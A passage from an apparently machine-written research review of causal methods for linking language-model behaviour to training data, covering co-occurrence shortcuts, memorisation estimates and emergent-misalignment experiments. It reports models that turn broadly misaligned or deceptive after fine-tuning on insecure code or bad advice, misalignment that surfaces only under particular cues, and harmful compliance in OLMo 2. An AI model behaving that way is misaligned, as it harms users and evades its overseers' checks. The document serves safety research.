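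Apple is also the correct answer, so we can't tell from this pair whether the model took a shortcut. Elazar and colleagues therefore wrote 194 "anti-patterns", which call for the same type of answer but probably not the same one. The model completed "Safari was sold to" with "Boeing". Both rows scored 0. This is evidence against the shortcut, because a model that relied only on co-occurrence would have answered "Apple" again.

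### What the 32 models showed

The method requires counting names in the training data, so Elazar and colleagues used models trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points.

| Models | Exact match | Pattern-object | Subject-object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 further training runs of BERT-base (average) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
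| ALBERT, four sizes | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |
| Untrained versions of these models | −0.77 to 0.08 | −3.52 to 3.58 | −0.12 to 0.48 |

For BERT-base, being the object that appears most often with a subject raised the chance of being the answer by about 19 points. This result varied little across the 25 further runs (standard deviation 0.58 points), so it does not depend on the random seed. Because those 25 runs repeat one design, the 32 models represent only seven designs.

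RoBERTa and BERT learned from the same data, but pattern-object co-occurrence had a far larger effect on RoBERTa. Elazar and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT and ALBERT had an extra training task involving pairs of sentences. Whatever the reason, the same statistic in the same corpus can have very different effects under different training procedures, so an estimate from one model may not apply to another.

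The averages also hide large differences between relations. Across the 25 BERT runs, subject-object co-occurrence had an effect of 57.7 points for manufacturers and 57.6 for capitals, but only 1.9 for places of birth, the relation in the Obama example.

### What the method takes on trust

The subject-object effect is close to zero in the untrained models, so the way the researchers built the rows did not create it. That explanation is harder to rule out for pattern-object co-occurrence, where an untrained ALBERT scored 3.58, more than the 3.10 of the smallest trained ALBERT. Elazar and colleagues also calculated that an imaginary model that always answers correctly would score at most 1.62 for any of the shortcuts, so correct answers alone could not explain the larger effects.

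Neither check can detect whether another property of the training data affects the answers. For instance, the causal graph omits how common a name is in the whole corpus. "France" may be the name most often found with "Paris" partly because it is common everywhere, and a model may simply favour common names.

The adjustment for co-occurrence is also coarse. Elazar and colleagues sorted the counts into five bins, with everything above 1,000 in the highest. "Paris" shares 31,535 sentences with "France" and 3,042 with "Germany", but the adjustment treats these counts as equal. Some of the estimated effect of being the most common object may therefore come from differences in co-occurrence within the top bin.

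In their 2022 paper, Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume they had observed every variable that affects both the co-occurrence and the answer, and that nobody can test this assumption with the same data. They recommend sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result, but leave it to future work. Nadkarni and colleagues, Elazar among them, later tested the effect of co-occurrence by retraining, which they present as a complement to observational studies.

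### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Cornfield and colleagues used sensitivity analysis in 1959 to examine whether a hidden factor could explain the association between smoking and lung cancer. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, extended the idea to confounders of any kind, including several at once. Their method needs two numbers:

- *a*, the largest ratio between how common any value of the confounder is among documents with the feature and among those without it
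- *b*, the largest ratio by which the confounder can change the chance of the outcome when the feature stays the same

With no true effect, such a confounder can produce a ratio between the two groups of at most

*a × b ÷ (a + b − 1)*

In the original sarcasm example, sarcastic documents were 4.4 times as likely as the rest to get a flag. Suppose nobody had labelled the topics. Politics made up 57% of the sarcastic documents and 4.5% of the others, so *a* is 12.8. The method flagged political documents ten times as often as cooking documents, so *b* is 10. The largest ratio that topic could produce is

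*12.8 × 10 ÷ (12.8 + 10 − 1) = 5.9*

Topic could therefore explain the whole association, as it did in that example. The formula gives the worst case, in which every sarcastic document and 7.8% of the others are about politics. The actual mix of topics produced a ratio of only 4.4.

Researchers seldom know *a* and *b* for a variable they have not measured, so they often calculate how large the two would have to be. If both are equal, the smallest value that could explain a ratio R is

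*R + √(R × (R − 1))*

Epidemiologists call this the E-value, and for a ratio of 4.4 it is 8.3. For a confounder to explain the whole association, if one of *a* and *b* is below 8.3, the other must be above it, and neither can be below 4.4. A weaker confounder might explain part of the association. If *a* and *b* are both 3, it accounts for a factor of at most 1.8, leaving a true ratio of at least 4.4 ÷ 1.8 = 2.4.

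Whether an E-value of 8.3 is reassuring depends on the subject. *Causality or confounding?* describes a medical study in which women who used antidepressants had 1.41 times the risk of miscarriage, which gives an E-value of 2.17. The researchers concluded that alcohol could explain the association, because its known links with both antidepressant use and miscarriage were stronger than 2.17.

Far larger ratios are common in text. One author wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the collection that Wiegand and colleagues examined. If that author had written 1% of the other tweets, *a* would be 99. Even if the author's tweets were only five times as likely to get a flag, this could produce a ratio of 4.8, enough to explain the ratio of 4.4. A large E-value is therefore much weaker evidence in a corpus of whole forums and websites than in medicine.

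Elazar and colleagues' published results are not enough to calculate an E-value, because their tables report only differences. For a difference between two rates, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends applying the E-value formula to the ratio of the rates. For example, an effect of 18.54 points could mean 20% against 1.5%, with an E-value of about 27, or 60% against 41.5%, with an E-value of 2.3. Later work such as *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) offers bounds that can be tighter, but no bound can show whether a hidden confounder exists.

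### Training order as a natural experiment

Random assignment can balance even confounders that nobody has thought of. Developers usually shuffle documents before training, so the documents used early should not differ systematically from those used late. Training order is therefore a natural experiment, in which something outside the researchers' control assigns a treatment more or less at random.

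Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used training order to measure memorisation, which they define as the effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that same text. Their method, difference-in-differences, comes from econometrics:

*effect = (after − before, for trained documents) − (after − before, for held-out documents)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average log-likelihood of a batch of documents rises from −100 to −90 when the model trains on it. Over the same period, the average for held-out documents rises from −102 to −98 because the model is getting better at language in general. The batch improved by 10 and the held-out documents by 4, so the effect of training on the batch is 6. The two groups do not have to start at the same level.

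The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, the model would have improved as much on the batch's documents as on the held-out ones. It also assumes that a document has no effect before the model trains on it. Duplicates could violate this assumption, since the model may already have seen the same text. Lesci and colleagues used a deduplicated version of the corpus.

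Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, whose developers published the training order and saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 steps. They tested the models on 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 of these checkpoints. The immediate effect was strongest early in training and followed the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Much of the effect then faded, and by the end of the first pass through the data, many batches had no detectable effect. The most recent batches had the largest effect. The biggest models memorised the most and retained it for longest, while the smallest retained nothing detectable.

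Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of effect with a randomized experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. They then repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B and compared the result with the model from the developer's own run, which used the same data order. One exposure raised a document's log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 per token, which makes each token about 2.2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

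Their results also show how training order can mislead. Early and late documents had almost equal effects at the end of the run, each raising log-likelihood by about 0.018, even though the model had lost far more of the early documents' effect. Checkpoints showed that documents from the first 4,000 steps had raised log-likelihood by 0.084 at their peak, but only 21% of this remained at the end. Those from after step 20,000 peaked at 0.022 and kept 82%. A high learning rate had given early documents a larger effect, and later training had erased most of it. Shuffling makes a document's position independent of its content, but its position still determines the learning rate applied to it.

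### Why broad behaviour is harder to trace

Training on a document also affects how well a model predicts similar documents. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, most of the inserted text came from papers on the preprint site arXiv. The model's predictions improved by 0.0421 per token on arXiv papers it never saw, nearly twice the 0.0232 that came from training on a paper directly. They improved by only 0.0066 on held-out posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Comparing the inserted papers with those posts would have given an estimated effect of roughly 0.059, about two and a half times too large. The held-out documents therefore need to come from the same source as the trained ones.

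Difference-in-differences can also miss broad harmful changes in behaviour, because it treats improvement on unseen text as a background trend and subtracts it. If training on sarcastic posts makes a model more contemptuous in general, the model may get better at predicting contemptuous text whether or not that text was in its training data. The improvement would then appear in both seen and unseen text and cancel out.

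Researchers could instead measure the behaviour directly, for example by counting belittling answers at every checkpoint. They would then need the amount of sarcasm in the training data to vary from one checkpoint to the next, but shuffling keeps it nearly constant. Pythia's developers trained on 1,024 sequences per step, or about a million between checkpoints. If 1% of the sequences were sarcastic, each interval would contain about 10,240 of them, and this number would typically vary by only about 100 by chance. Researchers therefore could not link a rise in belittling answers to sarcasm.

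The mix does change when developers move to a new stage, such as mid-training. But they usually change the topics, formats and learning rate at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison would confound the effects of all these changes.

### How much work exists on harm

In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) call causal methods underrepresented in language model development. One open research opportunity they list for pretraining is a model that predicts performance from the proportions of different sources. Recent causal estimates mostly concern narrower outcomes. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) uses another natural experiment, comparing pieces of words that just made it into a model's vocabulary with those that just missed. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) estimates how giving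 a document extra weight in training affects its memorisation.

The closest large study of models' opinions, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), reports correlations between training documents and models' answers in their support for eight policies, such as expanded welfare and restrictive migration. The average correlation was 0.88, though for Pythia it was 0.66, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93. Ceron and colleagues state that these associations do not establish that changing the data would change the model.

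Each correlation uses only eight points, one for each policy. The pretraining datasets also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's answers would probably match a dataset it never trained on almost as well as its own. The correlation was already present in most base models, so later fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation. The correlation does not show which documents or features matter.

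An early adjusted comparison concerns gender bias in image generators. A model amplifies bias when its images are more skewed than its training data, for example by showing even fewer female mechanics. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) notes that 59.5% of training captions mention gender, while the test prompts do not. Using only the captions that don't mention gender reduced the measured amplification from 12.57% to 8.66%. This corrects the comparison between data and output, but it does not identify which feature of the data caused the bias.

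General statistical tools would not supply the missing comparisons. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) presents a method that searches a set of texts for the property that a treatment changes most. It could help investigators who do not know which behaviour to look for, but it needs many independent treated and untreated cases, and a single model counts as only one.

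An observational study of harm would therefore need many models that differ in the suspected feature and have public training data, and few such models exist. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes OLMo as the only recent, competitive open family that releases its post-training data, training software and intermediate checkpoints. Other open models often share training data with it. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 shares seven datasets with SmolLM3 and seven with Marin-8B.

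Researchers who study harm have mostly changed the training data and retrained the model. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* did this with 4chan text, and *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) did it by removing sentences from a small corpus. Removing every toxic sentence reduced bias more than removing the same number of non-toxic sentences.

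## What happens when topic, task and format are varied separately?

Deleting the suspected documents and retraining cannot isolate the feature's effect if those documents also share a topic or format. Researchers who write their own fine-tuning data can avoid this problem by varying one property at a time. Their experiments suggest that misalignment depends more on the task in the training data than on the topic, but the size of each effect depends heavily on which tasks and topics they compare.

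### Building every combination

A factorial design uses a separate dataset for every combination of the properties under study. In the earlier example, a forum contained only sarcastic posts and the recipe sites contained no sarcasm. Researchers could instead write four datasets of equal size, with sarcastic and sincere text about both politics and cooking, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on each. Suppose the four models belittle users at these invented rates:

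| | Sincere | Sarcastic | Effect of sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| Politics | 6% | 20% | 14 points |

The *main effect* of sarcasm is its average effect across the topics, which is 8 points. The main effect of politics is the average of 4 and 16, or 10 points. There is also an *interaction*, because sarcasm does more harm in one topic than in the other:

*interaction = (20 − 6) − (4 − 2) = 12 points*

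A comparison of sarcastic politics with sincere cooking would show only that the rate of belittling answers is 20% for the first and 2% for the second. Of the 18 percentage points between them, 2 come from sarcasm, 4 from politics and 12 from the combination, but any three numbers that add up to 18 would fit this comparison equally well. A natural corpus with all four kinds of document would not solve the problem, because a model trained on the whole corpus has only one rate of belittling answers, while the factorial design provides one for each kind of document.

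Researchers can divide the test prompts in the same way, then train a model on one cell and test it on every cell. This shows whether misalignment is worse when the training data and the test prompt share a property. It also controls for prompts that tend to draw bad answers from any model, because every model gets the same prompts.

### The same code with a different request

Betley and colleagues used a simple version of this design when they discovered emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the three datasets. In the main one, users ask for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without a warning. One control pairs the same requests with secure code. The other keeps the insecure answers word for word but changes the requests, so that users ask for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

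*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that training on the insecure-code dataset led to misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Neither control produced broad misalignment. The large effect of insecure code therefore almost disappeared when the user had asked for it, which is an interaction between the code and the request.

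The design lacks a fourth cell, which would pair the educational requests with secure code. Such data would be strange, since the assistant would be ignoring the request. The educational requests also changed several things at once, since the user consented to the flaw, stated a purpose and knew the flaw was there. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training GPT-4o on insecure code raised deception by 23.1 points but misalignment on a general test by only 13.4, so concealment may be an important part of the cause. Researchers could test this by adding a warning to unrequested insecure code.

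Later tests make the educational control look less reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they added a note to the questions about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. The educational framing had made the misalignment depend on a cue instead of preventing it. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

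Nadaf's experiments with Qwen2.5-14B did not reproduce the original ordering, in which insecure code caused more misalignment than the educational version. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for models trained on the educational version. At the first training step, insecure code did push the model towards misaligned answers slightly harder than the educational version did, but the difference was only about 7% of the push the two datasets had in common, and ordinary chat data pushed harder than either.

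Insecure code itself can lower alignment in some much larger models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four model families it tested, including two Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights. Its only control dataset was secure code, so it cannot show whether the educational request would have reduced the effect.

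### Three topics and four tasks

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising one). Each of the 12 combinations had 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts, and every prompt had a good and a bad answer. In one medical advice example, a user who feels well on an antidepressant asks about stopping it, and the bad answer is to simply stop. In a finance summary, the bad answer turns a warning against holding too much of an employer's stock into a recommendation to do so.

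The researchers fine-tuned three models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on the bad answers from one cell at a time. They then tested each model on all 12 cells and on 240 broader prompts covering 29 topics. Misalignment was usually highest when the test task matched the training task, and varied much less with the topic of the test. Misalignment transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling people what to do.

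The task in the training data also affected how much misalignment appeared overall. The table gives the average percentage of misaligned answers across all 12 test cells.

| Model | Trained on advice | Tutoring | Critique | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.6 | 69.4 | 56.7 | 22.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 52.3 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 24.2 |

The topic made little difference to this average. For OLMo, it was 46.1% after training on medicine, 45.5% after sports and 47.9% after finance.

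The low figures for summarisation may partly reflect milder training data. Askin and colleagues normally kept a bad answer only if a judge model scored its alignment below 30 out of 100, but they raised the limit to 40 for summaries because too few scored below 30. The summaries therefore differed from the other examples in severity as well as task.

These averages are main effects, so they show that tutoring data cause more misalignment than summaries, but not that misalignment is greater when the test task matches the training task. That would be an interaction between training and test, and checking for it requires results for each combination of the two. Askin and colleagues give some of these for a related experiment in which a student model learns from a misaligned teacher. The student starts as a copy of the original model and learns to match the teacher's word probabilities on text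 screened for harmful content. Students are less misaligned than their teachers on average, but the pattern across tasks and topics is similar.

Take two Qwen3-14B students, one with a teacher trained on medical tutoring and one with a teacher trained on medical advice. The tutoring student gave misaligned answers to 65.2% of medical tutoring prompts and 74.8% of medical advice prompts. On its own, this suggests that misalignment does not follow the task. But advice prompts drew more bad answers from the advice student too, 87.5% against 44.2% for tutoring. Averaging the two matched cells and the two mismatched ones removes this difference between the prompts:

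*(65.2 + 87.5) ÷ 2 − (74.8 + 44.2) ÷ 2 = 16.9 points*

The same calculation works for other pairs of cells.

| What differs | What stays the same | Matched | Mismatched | Gain from matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring or advice (Qwen3-14B) | Medicine | 76.4% | 59.5% | 16.9 points |
| Medicine or finance (Qwen3-14B) | Tutoring | 63.3% | 49.1% | 14.2 points |
| Advice or summarisation (Llama-3.1-8B) | Medicine | 58.3% | 22.1% | 36.2 points |

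In Qwen, matching the topic mattered almost as much as matching the task when the tasks were tutoring and advice. The much larger gain in Llama came from two tasks that have little in common. The finding that task matters more than topic therefore depends on which tasks and topics are compared. Medicine, finance and sports all involve risky personal decisions, so a grid that included poetry or plumbing might show a larger effect of topic.

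The scoring could also have exaggerated the gains from matching. The same judge model selected the bad training answers and scored the test answers, with separate instructions for each cell. A model trained on one cell had therefore learned from answers the judge had rated as bad under that cell's instructions. But on the 240 broader prompts, where the judge used one set of instructions, misalignment still followed the task. The judge's ratings also matched a human annotator's on 88–96% of answers, depending on the task.

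Fine-tuning the misaligned models on good answers from almost any cell brought misalignment close to zero, whatever task had caused it. A developer could therefore fix a model with data unrelated to the cause, and the successful repair would not be evidence of what caused the misalignment.

### Separating the teacher from the text

A student usually learns from text that its teacher wrote, so the teacher supplies both the words and the behaviour. To separate the two, the student experiments by Askin and colleagues also crossed two teachers, one trained on medical tutoring and the other on sports summaries, with text written by each. Students of the tutoring teacher averaged 52.8% misaligned answers with its own text and 51.7% with the other teacher's. Students of the sports teacher averaged 16.4% with its own text and 12.8% with the other teacher's. Changing the teacher shifted the average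 by about 38 points, while changing the author of the text shifted it by 1 to 4.

Llama students became more misaligned even when they learned a misaligned teacher's word probabilities on standard solutions to mathematics problems. They gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. An investigator would not find the cause by searching those solutions for a harmful feature. The text still affected how strong the effect was, since the rate was 71.5% with answers to the broader prompts.

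### An artificial language

In natural language, it is hard to compare the similarity of two topics, such as medicine and finance, with the similarity of two tasks, such as advice and tutoring. Askin and colleagues therefore built artificial languages in which they could set how similar the topics and tasks were. A topic is a set of symbols with rules about which can follow which, and a task is a rule for choosing an answer from a sequence, such as giving the last symbol. Every task has a second valid answer, such as the first symbol, which the researchers arbitrarily labelled misaligned.

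A small model was trained from scratch, taught the aligned answers for every cell, and then briefly trained on the misaligned answers for one cell. In a world with five topics and six tasks, misaligned answers to the trained task rose by 84 to 93 points in every topic, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training topic. On other tasks, the increase ranged from about zero for a task with a very different rule to 59–78 points for one with a similar rule. Task similarity also mattered more than topic similarity in a larger world where similarity was graded.

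This result may be partly due to the design of the artificial language. Every input begins with a marker for its task, but no marker identifies the topic. The model could learn to give the other answer whenever it sees a certain marker, whatever the topic. In ordinary text, the vocabulary usually makes the topic obvious, while the task may be harder to identify. The researchers also acknowledge that the artificial answers contain nothing harmful. Training a model to choose the first symbol instead of the last may show how a changed rule spreads, but it cannot explain why training on bad medical advice would lead a model to praise dictators.

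The artificial setting allows experiments on pretraining that would be too expensive with a large model. When the researchers raised the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, the spread of misalignment after fine-tuning stayed at 15–18% for the easiest fine-tuning task but rose from about 7% to 15% for the hardest. The effect of the pretraining data therefore depended on the fine-tuning task, so an estimate from one task could be wrong for another.

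### Recasting the same content

All the tasks in the grid take the form of a conversation, so the grid cannot show the effect of format. An earlier comparison changed format and topic together. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports misalignment rates of up to 40% after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, compared with 6% for insecure code. A reader of the paper objected that the advice data also resemble the test questions much more closely than the code does, since in both a person asks in plain English what to do.

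*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* changed the format of training data while trying to keep the content the same. The researchers turned bad medical advice into code and insecure code into advice. They also recast as code a dataset of unpopular tastes from Woodruff's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*. For example, a statement about liking out-of-tune recorder solos became the text that a Python function returns. Across the models and datasets, changing the format lowered the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%.

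Content also matters when the format stays the same. In Woodruff's experiments, training on unpopular tastes led GPT-4.1 to give misaligned answers 15.9% of the time, and popular tastes had a notably smaller effect. Woodruff also varied popularity and strength of opinion independently, using longer answers that explained each preference. Unpopular tastes caused misalignment even when the model expressed them mildly.

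Recasting some examples changed more than their format. In one medical example, the assistant falsely tells a user that a new exercise routine rules out donating blood. The code version turns the user's circumstances into data fields, so the assistant is no longer giving bad advice to a worried person. When the researchers turned insecure code into advice, they added an explicit falsehood, which could itself affect misalignment. The original code contains a faulty check on web addresses and no comment about it, while in the advice version the assistant assures the user that the fault is fine. The recorder example is cleaner because the sentence stays the same.

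It is also unclear whether advice is the more harmful format or whether any rewriting weakens the effect. The paper describes advice as more harmful, but also describes drops in misalignment after conversion in both directions. If turning insecure code into advice lowered misalignment, format alone could not explain the result. To help settle this, researchers could use the double rewriting from *RATE*, converting advice into code and back, then comparing the restored advice with the code.

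### Distance and open-ended prompts

The same paper tests whether a model misbehaves more on prompts that resemble its training data. Before fine-tuning, the researchers recorded the model's activations on 822 real user prompts and measured how far they were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 rated how evil the model's answers were. The farther a prompt was from the training data, the less evil the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was only −0.07 before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also reports that the overlap between activations on training and test prompts could help explain alignment after fine-tuning.

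The correlation of −0.73 makes the relationship look stronger than it is for individual prompts. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance and averaged them in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between prompts. If that variation were random, a correlation of roughly −0.2 across individual prompts could produce one of about −0.7 across groups. They also report the result for the layer with the strongest correlation, although the pattern appeared in many layers.

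Open-endedness is a possible confounder. A request for advice leaves much more room for an evil answer than a request to translate a sentence. The researchers had GPT-5.4 rate how much freedom each prompt gave the model and compared the ratings with the prompts' distance from the training data. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, open-ended prompts were much closer. Distance might therefore predict evil answers only because nearby prompts leave more room for them. Insecure code showed no strong relationship between open-endedness and distance, so open-endedness alone cannot explain the result there.

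The near-zero correlation before fine-tuning doesn't rule out this explanation for the other three datasets. A well-behaved model may give harmless answers to both open-ended and restrictive prompts, and the difference may appear only once a model is willing to cause harm. To test whether misalignment is a general change of persona, the researchers also compared fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil. The instructed models showed no consistent relationship between distance and evil answers. But that comparison used models fine-tuned on insecure code, the one dataset for which open-endedness was not a serious problem. A better test for the advice datasets would compare near and distant prompts that leave the model equal freedom.

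Askin and colleagues did something similar in designing their broader test. They had a model rate how easily each prompt could lead to a coherent harmful answer, and they included equal numbers of prompts rated low, medium and high for each task. Prompts with higher ratings drew more misaligned answers after fine-tuning. Since every task had the same mix of ratings, this effect cannot easily explain the differences between tasks on the broader prompts, provided the ratings are accurate.

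Judge errors are a greater concern for the distance result than for the grid. GPT-5.4's ratings of evil correlated at only 0.60 with human ratings on 200 answers. Random errors would weaken the relationship with distance, but a bias toward rating advice as more evil than translations could help create it.

### When topic becomes a cue

In the grid, each model was fine-tuned only on harmful examples from one topic, with no harmless examples from other topics to suggest that the harm was limited to that one. Dubiński and colleagues included this contrast by mixing fish recipes containing poisonous ingredients with harmless recipes for other food. When 20% of the recipes were harmful, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, as were 4.3% when a user asked about making quick money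 in the maritime industry.

Format can become a cue in the same way. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when the researchers told the model to write its answer inside a Python template. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* used the standard conversational questions to measure the drop in misalignment after recasting, so the models trained on recast code might still have been misaligned on prompts that looked like code.

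How much topic and format matter therefore depends on what else is in the training data, which is another interaction. An experiment could cross the three topics and four tasks with two formats and with the presence or absence of harmless examples from other topics. That would require 48 datasets, or 144 training runs at three per dataset. Askin and colleagues report 20 to 75 minutes per run, so the fine-tuning would take between 48 and 180 hours on a single processor.

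## Does retraining without the suspected data confirm the attribution?

Researchers can test whether suspected documents in an existing dataset caused a behaviour by removing or editing them and retraining the model, whereas factorial experiments use data written for the purpose. The results so far are mixed. Removing the preference data most closely linked to harmful compliance cut that behaviour in OLMo 2 by more than half. In a similar experiment with OLMo 3, removing the highest-scoring documents was seldom more effective than removing random ones. Neither study compared its removals with removing random documents on the same topic, which would have been more informative.

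### Repeating a short stretch of training

Nadkarni and colleagues avoid the cost of a full pretraining run by repeating only a short stretch of it. Their recipe requires a model whose developers published its checkpoints, the order of its training data and the state of its optimiser (stored values that help set the size of each training step). It has three stages:

1. Select test questions on which the model shows the behaviour at a particular checkpoint.
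2. Find documents that might be responsible in the data used just before that checkpoint.
3. Edit or replace those documents, go back to the previous checkpoint and train on the altered data.

The researchers then compare the altered model with the original on the selected questions. Both models train on the remaining documents in the same order and at the same learning rate. Nadkarni and colleagues used this method on the one-billion-weight and seven-billion-weight versions of OLMo 2. They retrained the smaller model for 500 steps and the larger one for 150, early in pretraining, when the models were learning facts fastest.

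Selecting questions by their outcome can make random variation look like an effect. In one set of experiments, researchers selected exam questions that a model had just learned to answer. When they repeated the training on the original data, the models answered only 78–90% of those questions correctly. Since the data was the same, the loss was due to chance, which the researchers attribute to splitting the computation across processors. They therefore trained three to five models on the altered data and three to five on the original data, and compared the results.

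### Facts, exam questions and pronouns

One experiment tested whether documents that mention two names together, such as "Paris" and "France", help a model learn how the two are related. Elazar and colleagues had estimated this effect without retraining. Nadkarni and colleagues took facts that a model had just learned and replaced every document in the preceding data that contained both names with an unrelated document, nearly always of exactly the same length. This changed 0.5–4.7% of the documents, depending on the model and the point in training. Models trained on the altered data were less accurate on those facts, but they still scored 31–67 percentage points higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer. Co-occurrence in that stretch of data therefore helped the models learn, but it was far from the only cause.

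Accuracy fell to that baseline only when the researchers replaced every document containing *either* name, 17–44% of the data. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the replacements had not simply damaged the model. The learning that remained after the smaller replacement might have come from earlier documents, which the researchers did not change, or from chains of documents that connect the two names indirectly.

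Many exam questions have no pair of names to look for, so the researchers used keyword search and embedding search instead, and replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for each question. For the larger model, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 80.6% to 50.6% with keyword search and to 55.0% with embedding search. Both results are still about twice the 25% baseline.

These documents clearly mattered, but perhaps because of their topic rather than because they gave the answer. GPT-5 checked a sample of the selected documents and judged that 40–92% were on the same topic as the question, depending on the dataset and search method, but only 10–61% contained enough information to answer it. A better baseline would replace the same number of on-topic documents that lack the answer.

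The experiment on gender bias tested whether models could identify which person the pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." Nadkarni and colleagues selected pairs of sentences in which the model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the job and wrong when it didn't. They found training documents that mentioned those jobs and changed all the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender. Retraining on the edited documents reduced the bias in both models, for jobs associated with men and for jobs associated with women.

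The edit was broader than the hypothesis, because it also changed pronouns that referred to other people in the document. The selection of sentences could also exaggerate the effect, because every selected pair showed the bias at the start and any disturbance to the model could only reduce it. The repeated runs on unaltered data account for random variation, but an edit might disturb the model more than that. Changing pronouns in the same number of documents about other jobs would show how much of the reduction was specific to the jobs in the test.

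### Deleting a document or editing the feature

Nadkarni and colleagues describe a trade-off between large and small changes to the data. Removing whole documents is more likely to alter the model's behaviour but also alters word frequencies and the mix of subjects. Editing a few words tests a more precise hypothesis, but the effect may be too small to detect. The pronoun edit left the topic, source, format and almost every word of each document unchanged, so it provides much better evidence about pronouns than deleting the documents would have.

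However, editing documents can add a new signal as well as remove the suspected one. Changing "he" to "she" in documents about mechanics removes the association between mechanics and men, but also teaches the opposite association. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model belittles 12% of users after training on sarcastic posts, 9% if its developers delete those posts, and 5% if they rewrite them as warm and respectful replies. Of the seven-point reduction from rewriting, three points come from removing the sarcasm and four from adding warmth. Measuring the effect of sarcasm therefore requires a neutral edit, just as the pronoun experiment would need "they", though a developer who only wants a polite model can use whichever edit works best.

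### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Xiao and Aranguri, studied a harmful behaviour that nobody had deliberately put into the data. OLMo 2 usually refuses a harmful request, but after preference training it sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 prompts of this kind, with 100 answers to each, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time. Before preference training it almost never did, so the preference data or the way the developers trained on it must be responsible.

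That data consisted of 378,341 pairs of answers. The developers had collected answers from 20 language models, used GPT-4o to score them and marked the best as preferred. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

Xiao and Aranguri ranked all the pairs in three ways. Their own method, the probing vector, compares the model's activations on the two answers in a pair and measures how well the difference matches the change in the model's behaviour. The second method was LESS, the gradient method. For the third, a language model rated how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the rejected one. They then either removed the highest-ranked pairs or made the rejected answer in each the preferred one, and repeated the preference training. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

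| Method | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probing vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity rating | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

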